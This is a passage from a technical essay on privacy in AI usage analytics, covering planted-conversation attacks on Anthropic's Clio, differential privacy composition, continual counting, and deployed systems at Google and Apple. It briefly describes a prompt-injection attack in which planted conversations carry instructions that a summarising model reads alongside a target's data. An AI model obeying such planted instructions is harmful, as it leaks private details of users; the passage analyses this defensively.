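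Sampling is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose a study uses one in every hundred conversations. The target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker has to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample. If the rest of the attack works for 2% of targets, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the attacker learns the illness of one target in 5,000. Each target needs its own planted conversations, so exposing one person would take about 25 million planted conversations. The real number depends on the share of conversations Anthropic samples, which it has not published.

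Annamalai and colleagues accept that Clio's safety may depend on how impractical it is to plant potentially millions of conversations, but reply that criminals and competitors already operate on that scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, "industrial-scale" campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into other models. Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data these campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure measures the data taken from Claude, and someone planting conversations doesn't need useful replies.

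These campaigns show that a well-funded organisation could plant enough conversations, but not that one would want to. Copying Claude saves a company a lot of time and money, whereas an attacker who plants 25 million conversations learns one person's diagnosis. For most targets, there must be cheaper ways to learn that.

Annamalai and colleagues also argue that the pilot created better-informed attackers. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, may know a study's question and have some idea of its dates. For example, METR's sample had to span the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. Anthropic responds to the threat of a malicious researcher by saying that researchers never run the system themselves and that it tests every study on WildChat first. These measures guard against a malicious question, but they don't stop somebody from asking an innocent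 question and planting conversations separately, which Anthropic's threat model doesn't cover. Sampling would still limit such an insider's chance of success.

For occasional studies that sample a small share of conversations, Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems reasonable. But the protection comes mostly from sampling and keeping the dates secret, and much less from the summaries, minimum sizes and automated checks that gave Clio its reputation for privacy. When the attack appeared, Desfontaines similarly thought that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because it sampled conversations and partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. The second reason no longer holds, since anyone can now download the pilot's descriptions.

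### Seventy, twenty-nine and the one left over

Clio's counts can leak information even when nothing has been planted. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations that Clio also sorts by the user's level of frustration. Clio reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, but withholds the figure for high frustration because too few people are in that category. Every conversation has to be in one of the three categories, so a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

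100 − 70 − 29 = 1

The Census Bureau closes this kind of gap by withholding a second figure. Anthropic leaves such gaps open and counts them as a privacy harm only if they lead to one of the harms on its list.

That is defensible for a single release. The reader learns that one unknown person in a group of 100 was very frustrated, but has no obvious way to find out who. Rounding also hides the number in larger groups. With the same percentages in a group of 1,000, the missing category could contain anywhere from 0 to 20 conversations.

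The leftover count matters more to somebody who already knows the target is in the group. If the category were "mentions a plan to leave their employer" instead of high frustration, a manager who knew about the other 99 people would learn whether the hundredth had mentioned such a plan. Few people would know that much about a group drawn from all of Claude's users, but getting that knowledge would be easier if a company published such figures for each of its business customers.

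### Studying the same people twice

Anthropic argues that attackers gain little by combining its studies, because each one uses a new random sample from its own period. Subtracting one study's counts from another's leaves a mixture of thousands of different conversations. The company says it would revisit this if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time.

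A learning loop gives a company strong reasons to compare the same customers before and after a model change, and to ask repeated questions about the same conversations. The comparison is the most direct way to find out whether a new model has made customers less frustrated, and further questions are the natural next step when a study finds something surprising.

Suppose the group of 100 is a fixed set of customers, the company reports counts every week, and one new customer joins.

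| | Total | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 100 | 70 | 29 | withheld |
| Second week | 101 | 70 | 29 | withheld |

The number rose from 1 to 2, although the system withheld it both times. If nobody else's answer changed, the new customer was very frustrated, and anyone who knows who joined that week now knows this about them.

Repeated questions about one sample also give an attacker counts to use in a reconstruction attack. Anthropic warns researchers that two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so each run publishes counts for a new set of overlapping groups. The attacker would still have to work out which conversations were in which group, which is much harder here than with census blocks.

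Planting would also be easier if a company asked the same questions every week, because an attacker would know the questions and dates in advance. In the example with one conversation in a hundred, the attacker's chance of success was one in 5,000. A year of weekly attempts would raise that chance to about one in 100 if the target discussed the same illness with Claude every week.

A company might also include every conversation instead of a sample. It could afford to at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and doing so would help a monitoring system detect rare problems. The target's conversation would then always be in the study, and the attacker would need to plant dozens of conversations instead of thousands. The attack would still work less often as the number of conversations grew, but Anthropic's strongest reason for thinking it impractical would no longer apply.

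## What a formal guarantee for repeated releases requires

A company that studies the same customers every week needs a limit on what all its releases reveal together. Differential privacy can provide one because the privacy losses from separate releases add up predictably, though they also add up quickly.

### A year of daily releases

Suppose a company publishes a count every day, adding fresh noise each time with ε = 1. On any one day, a person's data changes the probability of the published number by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. The noise is independent from day to day, so the factors multiply, and over a year the limit is e^365. By the basic composition rule, the epsilons add up, so the company's ε for the year is 365. That is useless as a guarantee because e^365 has 159 digits.

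*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that this rule can't be improved if the guarantee has to hold without exception. The worst case is a person who adds 1 to every count in a year when the noise is positive every day. Each day's count then gives an attacker as much evidence as possible. But the chance of 365 positive draws in a row is one in 2^365, and in a normal year much of the evidence cancels out.

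The advanced composition rule takes advantage of this by allowing a small probability δ that the privacy loss exceeds the limit. If release j has privacy budget ε_j, the total is

ε = ½ · Σ_j ε_j² + √(2 · ln(1/δ) · Σ_j ε_j²)

The first term covers the average evidence from each release, which is at most ε_j²/2. The second allows for the total evidence to exceed its average by chance, and it grows only with the square root of the number of releases when they all have the same ε. The following totals are for a year of daily releases, with δ at one in a million.

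| Daily ε | Total by the basic rule | Total by the advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 283 |
| 0.1 | 36.5 | 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.65 | 1.02 |

The advanced rule barely helps a company that uses ε = 1 a day, but it does help one that sets the year's total in advance. To keep that total at 1, the company must add Laplace noise with a scale of 365 to every count under the basic rule, but only about 102 under the advanced rule.

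Both rules also apply to releases by different organisations, even if they don't coordinate. But no one tracks a person's total privacy loss across all of them, so a company can only limit its own share.

### A running count over eight steps

Composition treats each release as a new query on the data. Successive releases of a running count are almost the same query, so a method designed for running counts can be much more accurate for the same privacy guarantee. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently found such a method.

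Dwork and colleagues had in mind a website where people checked whether their symptoms might be swine flu. Health officials would want a running count of people with a fever. The guarantee covers the entire sequence of published counts. Adding or removing one event must not change the probability of any sequence by more than a factor of e^ε. This is an event-level guarantee, because it hides whether any single event happened. They thought that was enough for a website that most people would use once.

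The method arranges time as a binary tree. For eight time steps, it works as follows.

1. The system counts the events in each single step, in each pair of steps (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), in each half (1–4 and 5–8), and in all eight. That makes 15 sums.
2. It adds noise to each sum once, as soon as the last step in that sum is over.
3. To publish a running count, it adds up the fewest noisy sums that cover the steps so far.

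| Count after step | Noisy sums it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

An event at step 3 affects only four of the 15 sums: those for steps 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If each sum has a privacy budget of ε/4, which means Laplace noise with a scale of 4/ε, the total privacy loss for that event is ε. Adding the noisy sums together does not increase that loss, because calculations that use only protected outputs cannot reveal anything more about the data.

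Differencing no longer works. An attacker who subtracts the count after step 2 from the count after step 3 gets the noisy sum for step 3, with noise several times larger than the event they are looking for. They can't average the noise away either, because the system reuses the same noise whenever it reuses a sum.

### A running count over a million steps

Henzinger and Safavi's *Securing Dynamic Data* compares the tree with two simpler methods. One adds fresh noise to every published count. The other adds noise to each step as it arrives, then sums the noisy steps. For 2^20 steps (1,048,576) at ε = 1, the three methods have these errors:

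| What gets the noise | Scale of each noise draw | Draws in one published count | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every published count | 1,048,576 | 1 | about 1.5 million |
| Every step | 1 | up to 1,048,576 | up to about 1,450 |
| Every sum in the tree | 21 | up to 20 | up to about 130 |

Publishing zero every time would give a smaller error than the first method, since the true count can never exceed 1,048,576. The first method's error is so large because an event at the first step affects every later count, so the budget has to cover a million releases. Advanced composition, with bell-curve noise and a δ of one in a million, would reduce the error to about 5,500, which is still about 40 times the tree's error.

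In the second method, each event affects only one noisy number, but the errors accumulate as the stream gets longer. The tree is a compromise between the two. It has 21 levels, so each event affects 21 sums, and no count needs more than 20 of them. A Laplace draw with scale 21 has a standard deviation of √2 × 21, so the worst error is

√2 × 21 × √20 ≈ 133

On a count of half a million, that is less than 0.03%. Doubling the length of the stream adds only one level, and even after a trillion steps the worst standard deviation would be about 370.

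### How much better could a method be?

Dwork and colleagues also proved that the error of any such counter must grow at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of steps.

A stream of 2^20 steps with no events except one block of ten in a row has more than 100,000 non-overlapping places where the block could be. If every published count is off by less than 5, anyone can find the block by looking for where the count first exceeds 5. Suppose the counter is that accurate at least half the time. Removing the block changes ten events, so it changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. On an empty stream, the published counts must therefore still indicate each possible place with a probability of at least about 1 in 44,000. With more than 100,000 places, those probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible, so the counter can't be that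 accurate half the time.

So at ε = 1, no method can reliably keep a million counts within 5 of the truth. The tree's largest error over the whole stream grows with (log T)². This left a gap between the best known method and the best known lower bound on error, which remained for 16 years.

Two teams closed this gap in 2026. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that the largest error must grow with (log T)² when δ is zero. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved the same bound and extended it to very small values of δ and to the average squared error. According to Upadhyay (2026), in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, the second proof came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The proof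 uses tree geometry related to the geometry in an earlier paper by Bairaktari and Larsen.

The limits apply even if the system has the whole stream in advance, so the difficulty comes from publishing every running total, not from publishing before later data arrive. A better method can still reduce the error by a constant factor, which may matter a lot in practice. Rare events are also easier to count accurately. Bairaktari and colleagues describe earlier work in which the (log T)² term depends on the number of events instead of the number of steps, so a counter for a rare software crash could be more accurate than the tree.

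### From counting to training a model

Training a model also produces a running total. In each round, the system computes an update from some people's data and adds it to the model, so the model after 1,000 rounds is its starting point plus the sum of 1,000 updates. Each update is a long list of numbers instead of a 0 or a 1, so one unusual person's update could be enormous, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

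The solution is clipping. The system chooses a maximum length ζ and shrinks any longer update v to fit:

clip(v) = v · min(1, ζ / ‖v‖)

With ζ = 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), with the same direction but a fifth of the influence. The system then adds noise proportional to ζ.

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, adds independent noise in every round. To keep that noise small, it relies on each round using a random sample of the data, so that an attacker can't be sure whether a given person was in the sample. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, point out that random sampling is hard to arrange in federated learning, where the operator has little control over which phones are available. Their method, DP-FTRL, uses the noise from the binary tree instead, and its guarantee holds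 in whatever order the data arrives.

The tree works because its noise is correlated. Successive totals share most of their noise, so the noise doesn't build up. Matrix factorisation generalises this by searching for the best pattern of correlations. *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) notes that matrix factorisation includes DP-FTRL as a special case and improves on it.

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain the idea with a simple pattern in which each round removes part of the noise from the round before. If g_t is the clipped update in round t and z_t is fresh noise, the system uses

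g_t + z_t − λ · z_(t−1)

With λ = 0.99, each round cancels 99% of the previous round's fresh noise in the running total. But the cancellation also helps an attacker, who can combine successive rounds to remove some of the noise around one person's update. The fresh noise therefore has to be about seven times as large as independent noise to give the same guarantee. Even so, after 10,000 rounds the error in the final total has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 100 for independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in each round.

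Individual updates get noisier, by about a factor of ten in this example, but the model depends on their total. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved that the advantage extends to the quality of the trained model in linear regression, and they got good results in experiments with neural networks.

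All these figures apply only when each person's data enters the total once. Kairouz and colleagues corrected their paper on this point. The first published version miscalculated the privacy loss when training went through the same data several times, because one person could then contribute to several steps of the tree and more than once to the same sum. In the eight-step tree, someone with data in steps 3 and 7 counts twice in the sum for steps 1–8.

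### One event, one day or a whole history

Suppose somebody uses a service ten times a day for a year, and the company publishes a running count of uses with ε = 1. How much this protects that person depends on the unit of privacy.

| Unit that has ε = 1 | What the guarantee hides | Limit on ε for the person's whole year |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Whether they used the service at 9:14 on a certain Tuesday | 3,650 |
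| One day | Whether they used it at all that Tuesday | 365 |
| Everything they contribute | Whether they ever used it | 1 |

The last column follows from group privacy, the rule that a guarantee covering one event with ε covers k events with kε. The proof above used the same rule for its block of ten events. The kε bound is a worst case, but attackers can get some way towards it by adding up many events, as Guan and colleagues' attack on noisy location counts did.

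If δ is above zero, the event-level guarantee can run out much sooner. By the version of the rule in Harrison and Leeman, δ for k events becomes

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, this exceeds 1 at 15 events. A probability can't be higher than 1, so the rule gives no protection to a person with 15 events. A designer who knows exactly how the system adds noise can usually get a better limit by calculating it directly.

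To protect everything a person contributes, the system can limit each person to k events and make the noise k times as large. With a limit of 30 events, the worst standard deviation of the tree's noise over a million steps rises from about 130 to about 4,000. That is only 0.8% of a count of half a million, but it is twice a count of 2,000 and would hide it.

The event-level guarantee requires much less noise and may be enough for a symptom checker. It is not enough for a chatbot that somebody consults about the same illness every week, because an attacker could learn about the illness without knowing which week it came up.

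### Why a lifetime budget runs out

Now suppose the company wants to publish the number of active customers every day, forever, with a fixed ε for each customer's lifetime. It could add fresh noise each day, using half of its remaining privacy budget each time, and never run out. If the lifetime ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3 on the first day, 1,450 on the tenth and 1.5 million on the twentieth. Reducing the daily budget more slowly would delay this growth, but the noise would still have to grow without limit.

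No cleverer method avoids the problem. Dwork and colleagues' 2015 membership attack on noisy averages applies here if each day's activity is treated as a yes-or-no attribute of the customer. If the counts are typically off by E, the attack requires roughly E² of them, ignoring constants. An error of 50 would protect customers for about 2,500 daily counts, or 25 days if the company publishes 100 different counts a day. Real activity doesn't fit the proof's assumptions exactly, so an attack might take longer, but a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

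So the company must either let its figures become less accurate or stop counting people after a certain number of contributions. Such a limit distorts the statistics, because the heaviest users are excluded first. It also requires the system to track how much each person has contributed, and a person with two accounts can exceed the limit.

Another option is to renew the budget, for example with ε = 1 per month. This is a guarantee about any single month, but somebody who stays for five years has a total ε of 60 by the basic rule.

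Some statistics avoid most of this problem because they rarely change by much. If the list of customers is fixed, the share who have ever tried a feature can only rise. Dwork and colleagues describe a method that keeps publishing the old figure until the true one has moved by, for example, ten percentage points. That can happen only about ten times, however long the stream is, so the system can divide most of its budget among ten releases, even when it protects a person's whole history. The decision to leave a figure unchanged also depends on people's data, so the method adds noise to that decision too, and the error still grows slowly with time.

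### What ε means for an attacker

A limit on ε is also a limit on every attack described in the earlier sections, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that the definition is equivalent to a limit on how well anyone can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. For membership inference, it means that

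true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Whether the attack flags a person depends on the output, so including that person's data can make a flag at most e^ε times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. If the attack flags 0.1% of people who didn't contribute and δ is zero, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Most contributors an attack can catch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
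| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

The same limit applies to attribute inference if the two datasets differ in one person's sensitive value. DeSIA, the attack on census tables, had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 140. With a δ of zero, a system would need an ε of at least ln(140), or about 4.9, to allow that ratio. The tables DeSIA attacked were exact, so they had no finite ε.

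The percentages in the table are upper limits. At ε = 5, an attack may catch fewer than 14.8% of contributors, because real attackers usually know less than the proof assumes. But at ε = 7 the limit is so high that the guarantee hardly constrains this kind of attack, and a company that uses ε = 1 per person per day reaches that level within a week. Any further protection depends on what the attacker doesn't know, which is much harder to prove.

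An auditor can also use the inequality to check a company's claims. If a product is claimed to have an ε of 2 but the auditor finds a ratio of 140, the proof or the software contains a mistake. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of trials, though, and a failed attack doesn't confirm the claim.

### What the guarantee has to state

An ε means almost nothing unless the company also states what unit the guarantee protects and what it means for two datasets to differ by one unit. Pillutla and colleagues list both among the basic components of a guarantee. If the unit is a person, the second dataset might leave one person out or replace them with someone else. Using the replacement definition can double ε for the same system.

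The company should say what period the privacy budget covers, because "ε = 1" could refer to one release, a month or a customer's lifetime. It should also give δ and say whether the budget ever renews. A new product that uses the same people's data has to draw on the same budget, or the total is wrong.

The guarantee also has to cover every output that depends on the data. If a company publishes protected weekly counts but its engineers see the exact counts on an internal dashboard, the guarantee doesn't limit what the engineers, or anyone they share the dashboard with, can learn. Less obvious outputs include error logs, the list of groups too small to publish, and the choice of which model to release after comparing several on private data.

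In a learning loop, earlier outputs influence later data because people respond to the changed model. An attacker can also read this week's figures before deciding what to plant next week. The proof therefore has to cover inputs that depend on earlier outputs. Pillutla and colleagues show that with bell-curve noise, the guarantee is as strong for such inputs as for data fixed in advance, provided that the limit on each person's influence always holds. They warn that this isn't true of every method, and *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) establishes a gap between guarantees for fixed data and guarantees for inputs that depend on earlier outputs.

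Finally, the company has to say who can see the data before noise is added. In the basic tree method, a trusted operator holds the exact sums, and the guarantee doesn't protect against that operator, a hacker who breaks in or a court that demands the records. Dwork and colleagues designed their counter so that even its internal memory is differentially private, which protects people if somebody looks inside once. They prove that protecting against somebody who watches the memory the whole time makes the error grow at least with the square root of the number of steps, as it does when every phone adds its own noise before sending anything. Over a million steps, this raises the error from about 130 to about 1,450. Secure aggregation and sealed processors are attempts to get close to the smaller error without a trusted operator, but the guarantee then depends on the cryptography or the hardware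 as well as on the noise.

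## Deployed systems that state a formal guarantee

Google and Apple have described how they use differential privacy when learning from their users' data. Their guarantees differ in what the privacy budget covers, how often it renews, and whom users must trust.

### Google's keyboard models

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and to rank possible words as someone types. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal guarantee, and that Google would require one for every future neural language model in Gboard. In each round, Google's server sums the updates from at least 6,500 phones and adds noise using the DP-FTRL algorithm.

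The unit of privacy is a device, so the guarantee covers everything a phone contributes during one training run. A timer keeps each phone from taking part again for two to six days, and no phone took part more than eight times in a run.

Xu and colleagues state their guarantees mainly in ρ, the measure of privacy loss used earlier for repeated counts with bell-curve noise. For seven word-ranking models they also give ε, which ranges from 5.13 to 9.56 with a δ of one in ten billion. An ε of 9 looks almost worthless, since e^9 is about 8,100. But with so small a δ, the ε has to cover extremely rare outcomes. For bell-curve noise, ρ gives a much tighter limit on ordinary attacks:

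true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + √(2ρ))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The limits below are for an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-contributors.

| Model | ρ | ε | Most contributors an attack can catch, by ε | The same, by ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, word ranking | 0.32 | 5.1 | 17% | 1.1% |
| German, word ranking | 0.89 | 9.0 | no limit | 4.0% |
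| European Portuguese, next word | 1.86 | 13.7 | no limit | 12% |

(The last ε is converted from ρ in the same way as the others.)

The Portuguese model has the weakest guarantee because only about 830,000 phones were available to train it. Google gets stronger guarantees by increasing the noise and the number of phones per round together. Training with 500 phones per round and a noise level of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as training with 6,500 phones and a noise level of 7. The noise per phone is the same in both cases, but the second masks each phone's contribution with 13 times as much total noise. When the population is small, the same phones have to take part more often, which offsets the privacy gain.

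In live tests in US English, the private model performed about as well as its non-private predecessor. People picked 0.39% fewer of its suggestions, while its accuracy was 0.11% higher. In five European markets, the private neural models clearly outperformed the simpler word-sequence models they replaced.

Each guarantee covers only one training run. In Spain, Google replaced one next-word model (ρ = 0.81) with another (ρ = 0.35), and also trained a word-ranking model (ρ = 0.89). A phone that took part in all three runs has a total ρ of 2.05, which raises the limit on an attack's success from 4% under the weakest single guarantee to 14%. Xu and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from tuning the training settings, which they describe as modest.

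People have to trust Google's server to add the noise and not to inspect individual updates. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered the words a person typed, and largely their order, with high accuracy. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the server, but it slowed training noticeably, and Xu and colleagues used it for only two models.

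### Less noise, and less trust in Google

Google has since improved how it adds noise. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* that switching from the binary tree to matrix factorisation reduced one production model's ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with no other change. However, the server had to store hundreds or thousands of past noise vectors, each the size of the model. Their newer method needs about four and works about as well.

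Daly and colleagues describe a system that trains on encrypted uploads inside sealed processors. All the data arrives before training starts, so the program can spread out each phone's turns evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, this reduced the most times any phone took part from eight to three. Google then tested a new English model with a ρ of 0.215 against the production model, which had a ρ of 0.641, on 3.5 million devices per group. The lower ρ reduces the limit on an attack from 2.5% to 0.7%. People typed about as fast with either model and changed about as many words.

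Outsiders can read the training program, and phones upload data only if the program appears in a public log. The program also can't rerun a round whose result it has already released. A second result with fresh noise would reveal more about the same people. Users no longer have to trust Google's account of what the server does, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed processors have known weaknesses.

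### Apple's device statistics

When Apple adopted differential privacy in 2016, it had each device add noise to data before sending it, so that users would not have to trust Apple with their true data. Apple did not publish its privacy budgets, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by decompiling the software and watching it run (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

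Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could send up to 14 items a day: two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search item at ε = 1 each.

2 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 1 + 1 = 16

The links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, so their actual daily budget was 6. The budget renewed every day, unused budget carried over, and there was no lifetime cap, so the total for the four features could reach 5,840 after a year. A test version of iOS 11 added at least 29 to the daily budget.

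Daily renewal matters most for facts that stay the same. Suppose a phone reports every day whether its owner uses a certain emoji, with ε = 1. Each report is true 73% of the time, so one report reveals little. But anyone who linked 30 reports to the same phone could take the majority answer and be right more than 99% of the time. Apple attaches no device identifiers to the reports, which makes linking them much harder. That protection may be effective, but it is not part of the differential privacy guarantee, and users have to trust Apple to maintain it.

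Apple later published some of its privacy budgets in its *Differential Privacy Overview*. Keyboard suggestions and lookup hints each have an ε of 4, with up to two reports a day. Emoji have an ε of 4 and health data types an ε of 2, with one report a day each. If every report uses the full ε, the combined ε for these four features can reach 22 a day.

Adding noise on every device also makes the results much less accurate. When Apple wanted to learn what people photograph at popular places, this method found only the most prominent patterns. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the method that replaced it.

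1. Each phone picks one random pair of a place and a category, such as Central Park and "person", and adds some noise.
2. It splits the result into two encrypted shares, each meaningless without the other.
3. Two servers each add up one set of shares, and release their totals only if enough phones have contributed.
4. Apple combines the two totals.

Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5 million pairs using groups of 150,000 phones. Users have to trust that nobody holds the keys to both servers. The guarantee covers one histogram, and Apple listed accounting for several histograms together as a next step.

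In its 2025 account of Genmoji and related features, Apple also describes a way to learn from emails without collecting them. A language model writes artificial emails on many topics. Phones whose owners have opted in compare these with a few recent real emails and report, with noise, which artificial one is closest. Apple learns which are chosen most often and can write variations for another round. For example, a popular message about tennis might lead to one about soccer. This loop may query the same phones repeatedly, but the account gives no ε, δ or renewal period. Apple says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it, which suggests substantial noise in each round, but outsiders can't calculate what several rounds reveal together.

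### Urania

Clio describes conversations in prose, which none of these systems does. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed at Google that also does this, with a formal guarantee.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a program converts the summary into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre.
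3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

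The attack on Clio worked because one model read the target's summary alongside the attacker's planted instructions. In Urania, no model reads two people's conversations together. A planted instruction might make the model choose absurd keywords in step 4, but only for the attacker's own conversation. Whatever the model does, one conversation can change at most five keyword counts by 1 each, and the noise is large enough to hide that. The model in step 5 receives only keywords that are already protected, so it can't reveal anything else. The guarantee therefore holds even if every model fails to follow its privacy instructions.

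The total ε is the sum of the privacy budgets for the clusters, the group sizes and the keyword counts. In the main experiments, building the keyword list from the conversations used an additional ε of 1.

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues built Simple-Clio, a simplified version without formal protection, and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found, and asked a language model which system's summaries were better.

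| ε for clusters | ε for keyword counts | Total ε, including sizes and keyword list | Simple-Clio's topics found | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% | not tested |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

At the strictest setting, Urania produced about 300 groups instead of 3,700. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering, because more noise can place some cluster centres so far from the conversations that none are assigned to them. A better clustering algorithm might recover some of the lost topics.

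The judge's preference for Urania is poor evidence of quality. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which doesn't help anyone studying how people use the chatbot. When the judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

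Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks by putting one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs. An attacker then tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation was included. The attacker's AUC was 0.58 for Simple-Clio and 0.53 for Urania at an ε of 21. With so few runs, chance could easily produce the difference between these scores. Urania's proof is much stronger evidence of its privacy than this test.

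The proof covers a single conversation, not everything a user discusses. A learning loop would need user-level protection and a guarantee that holds as new conversations keep arriving, both of which Liu and colleagues leave as open problems.

### Private insights in the Recorder app

Urania does not appear to be deployed. Google presented it as a framework in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), and in June 2026 *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) still listed private clustering as future work.

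Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced that Google uses a simpler system to study Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes speech. Phones whose owners have turned on a sharing setting upload some encrypted transcripts. Inside a sealed processor, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Google receives only noisy counts, and the system withholds categories that are too rare. The privacy guarantee comes from the counting and doesn't depend on the model's prompt, so analysts can change the prompt at any time.

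Counting also loses little accuracy. If each transcript adds 1 to a single category, the noise at an ε of 1 typically changes a count by only about 1. Tandon reports that production runs handle up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time, so the error in a common category would be negligible. Unlike Clio, however, Google's system can't describe a pattern in detail.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level" with an ε of 1, but Cheu and colleagues define it more narrowly, as protecting a single upload from a device. The two descriptions agree only if each person uploads once. The published rules limit how often the system can use any one upload, but not how many uploads a person makes. Cheu and colleagues plan to let analysts choose a wider unit of protection, such as everything a person contributes in a week.

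The guarantee also assumes that Google and the processor's maker don't collude. It does not cover side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that adds cryptographic aggregation to the sealed hardware to reduce reliance on any one party.

### How to check a guarantee

An auditor can test a claimed ε by planting made-up records. For a keyboard model, the auditor might train it many times, have a test phone type a strange sentence in half of the runs, and try to tell from each finished model whether the sentence was there. The limit on membership inference, rearranged, then gives a lower bound:

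ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If the auditor detects the sentence in 40% of the runs that had it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the others, ε is at least ln(40), or about 3.7.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. Suppose the attack gives the right answer in all of 2,000 runs, half with the sentence and half without. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the audit shows with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 5.6. The auditor could not detect a company that claimed an ε of 6 when the real value was 20. Xu and colleagues mention that Google ran a broadly similar test on an earlier keyboard model that had no formal guarantee. That test could provide evidence against memorisation but could not set an upper limit on it.

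Reading the code can reveal problems that such tests miss. Tang and colleagues found this way that Apple renewed its privacy budget daily, which no attack on a single report would have shown. But they had only the compiled program and could not verify that its noise algorithms were correct.

Cheu and colleagues give an example of a flaw that a careful reviewer should catch. Their system sets the amount of noise using the 83rd percentile of the number of categories each person contributes to. If it calculated this percentile exactly, an attacker could mix Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd percentile would then equal Alice's number of categories, so the amount of noise would reveal whether she had one or two. Their system avoids this by protecting the percentile with differential privacy as well. Google has published the code for its sealed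 processors, so outsiders can look for such flaws, but reading code won't uncover a fault in the processor itself.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). NIST advises evaluators to consider ε together with the unit of privacy, and then to examine what the guarantee depends on, including the algorithm, the software and the security of the original data. An evaluator who followed this advice would notice the difference between a user and an upload in the Recorder guarantee, and would have to ask Apple for the numbers missing from its 2025 account. But the guidance is not a certification scheme, and a company can thoroughly document a weak guarantee, such as one with an ε of 50.

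### Do the stated epsilons limit the attacks?

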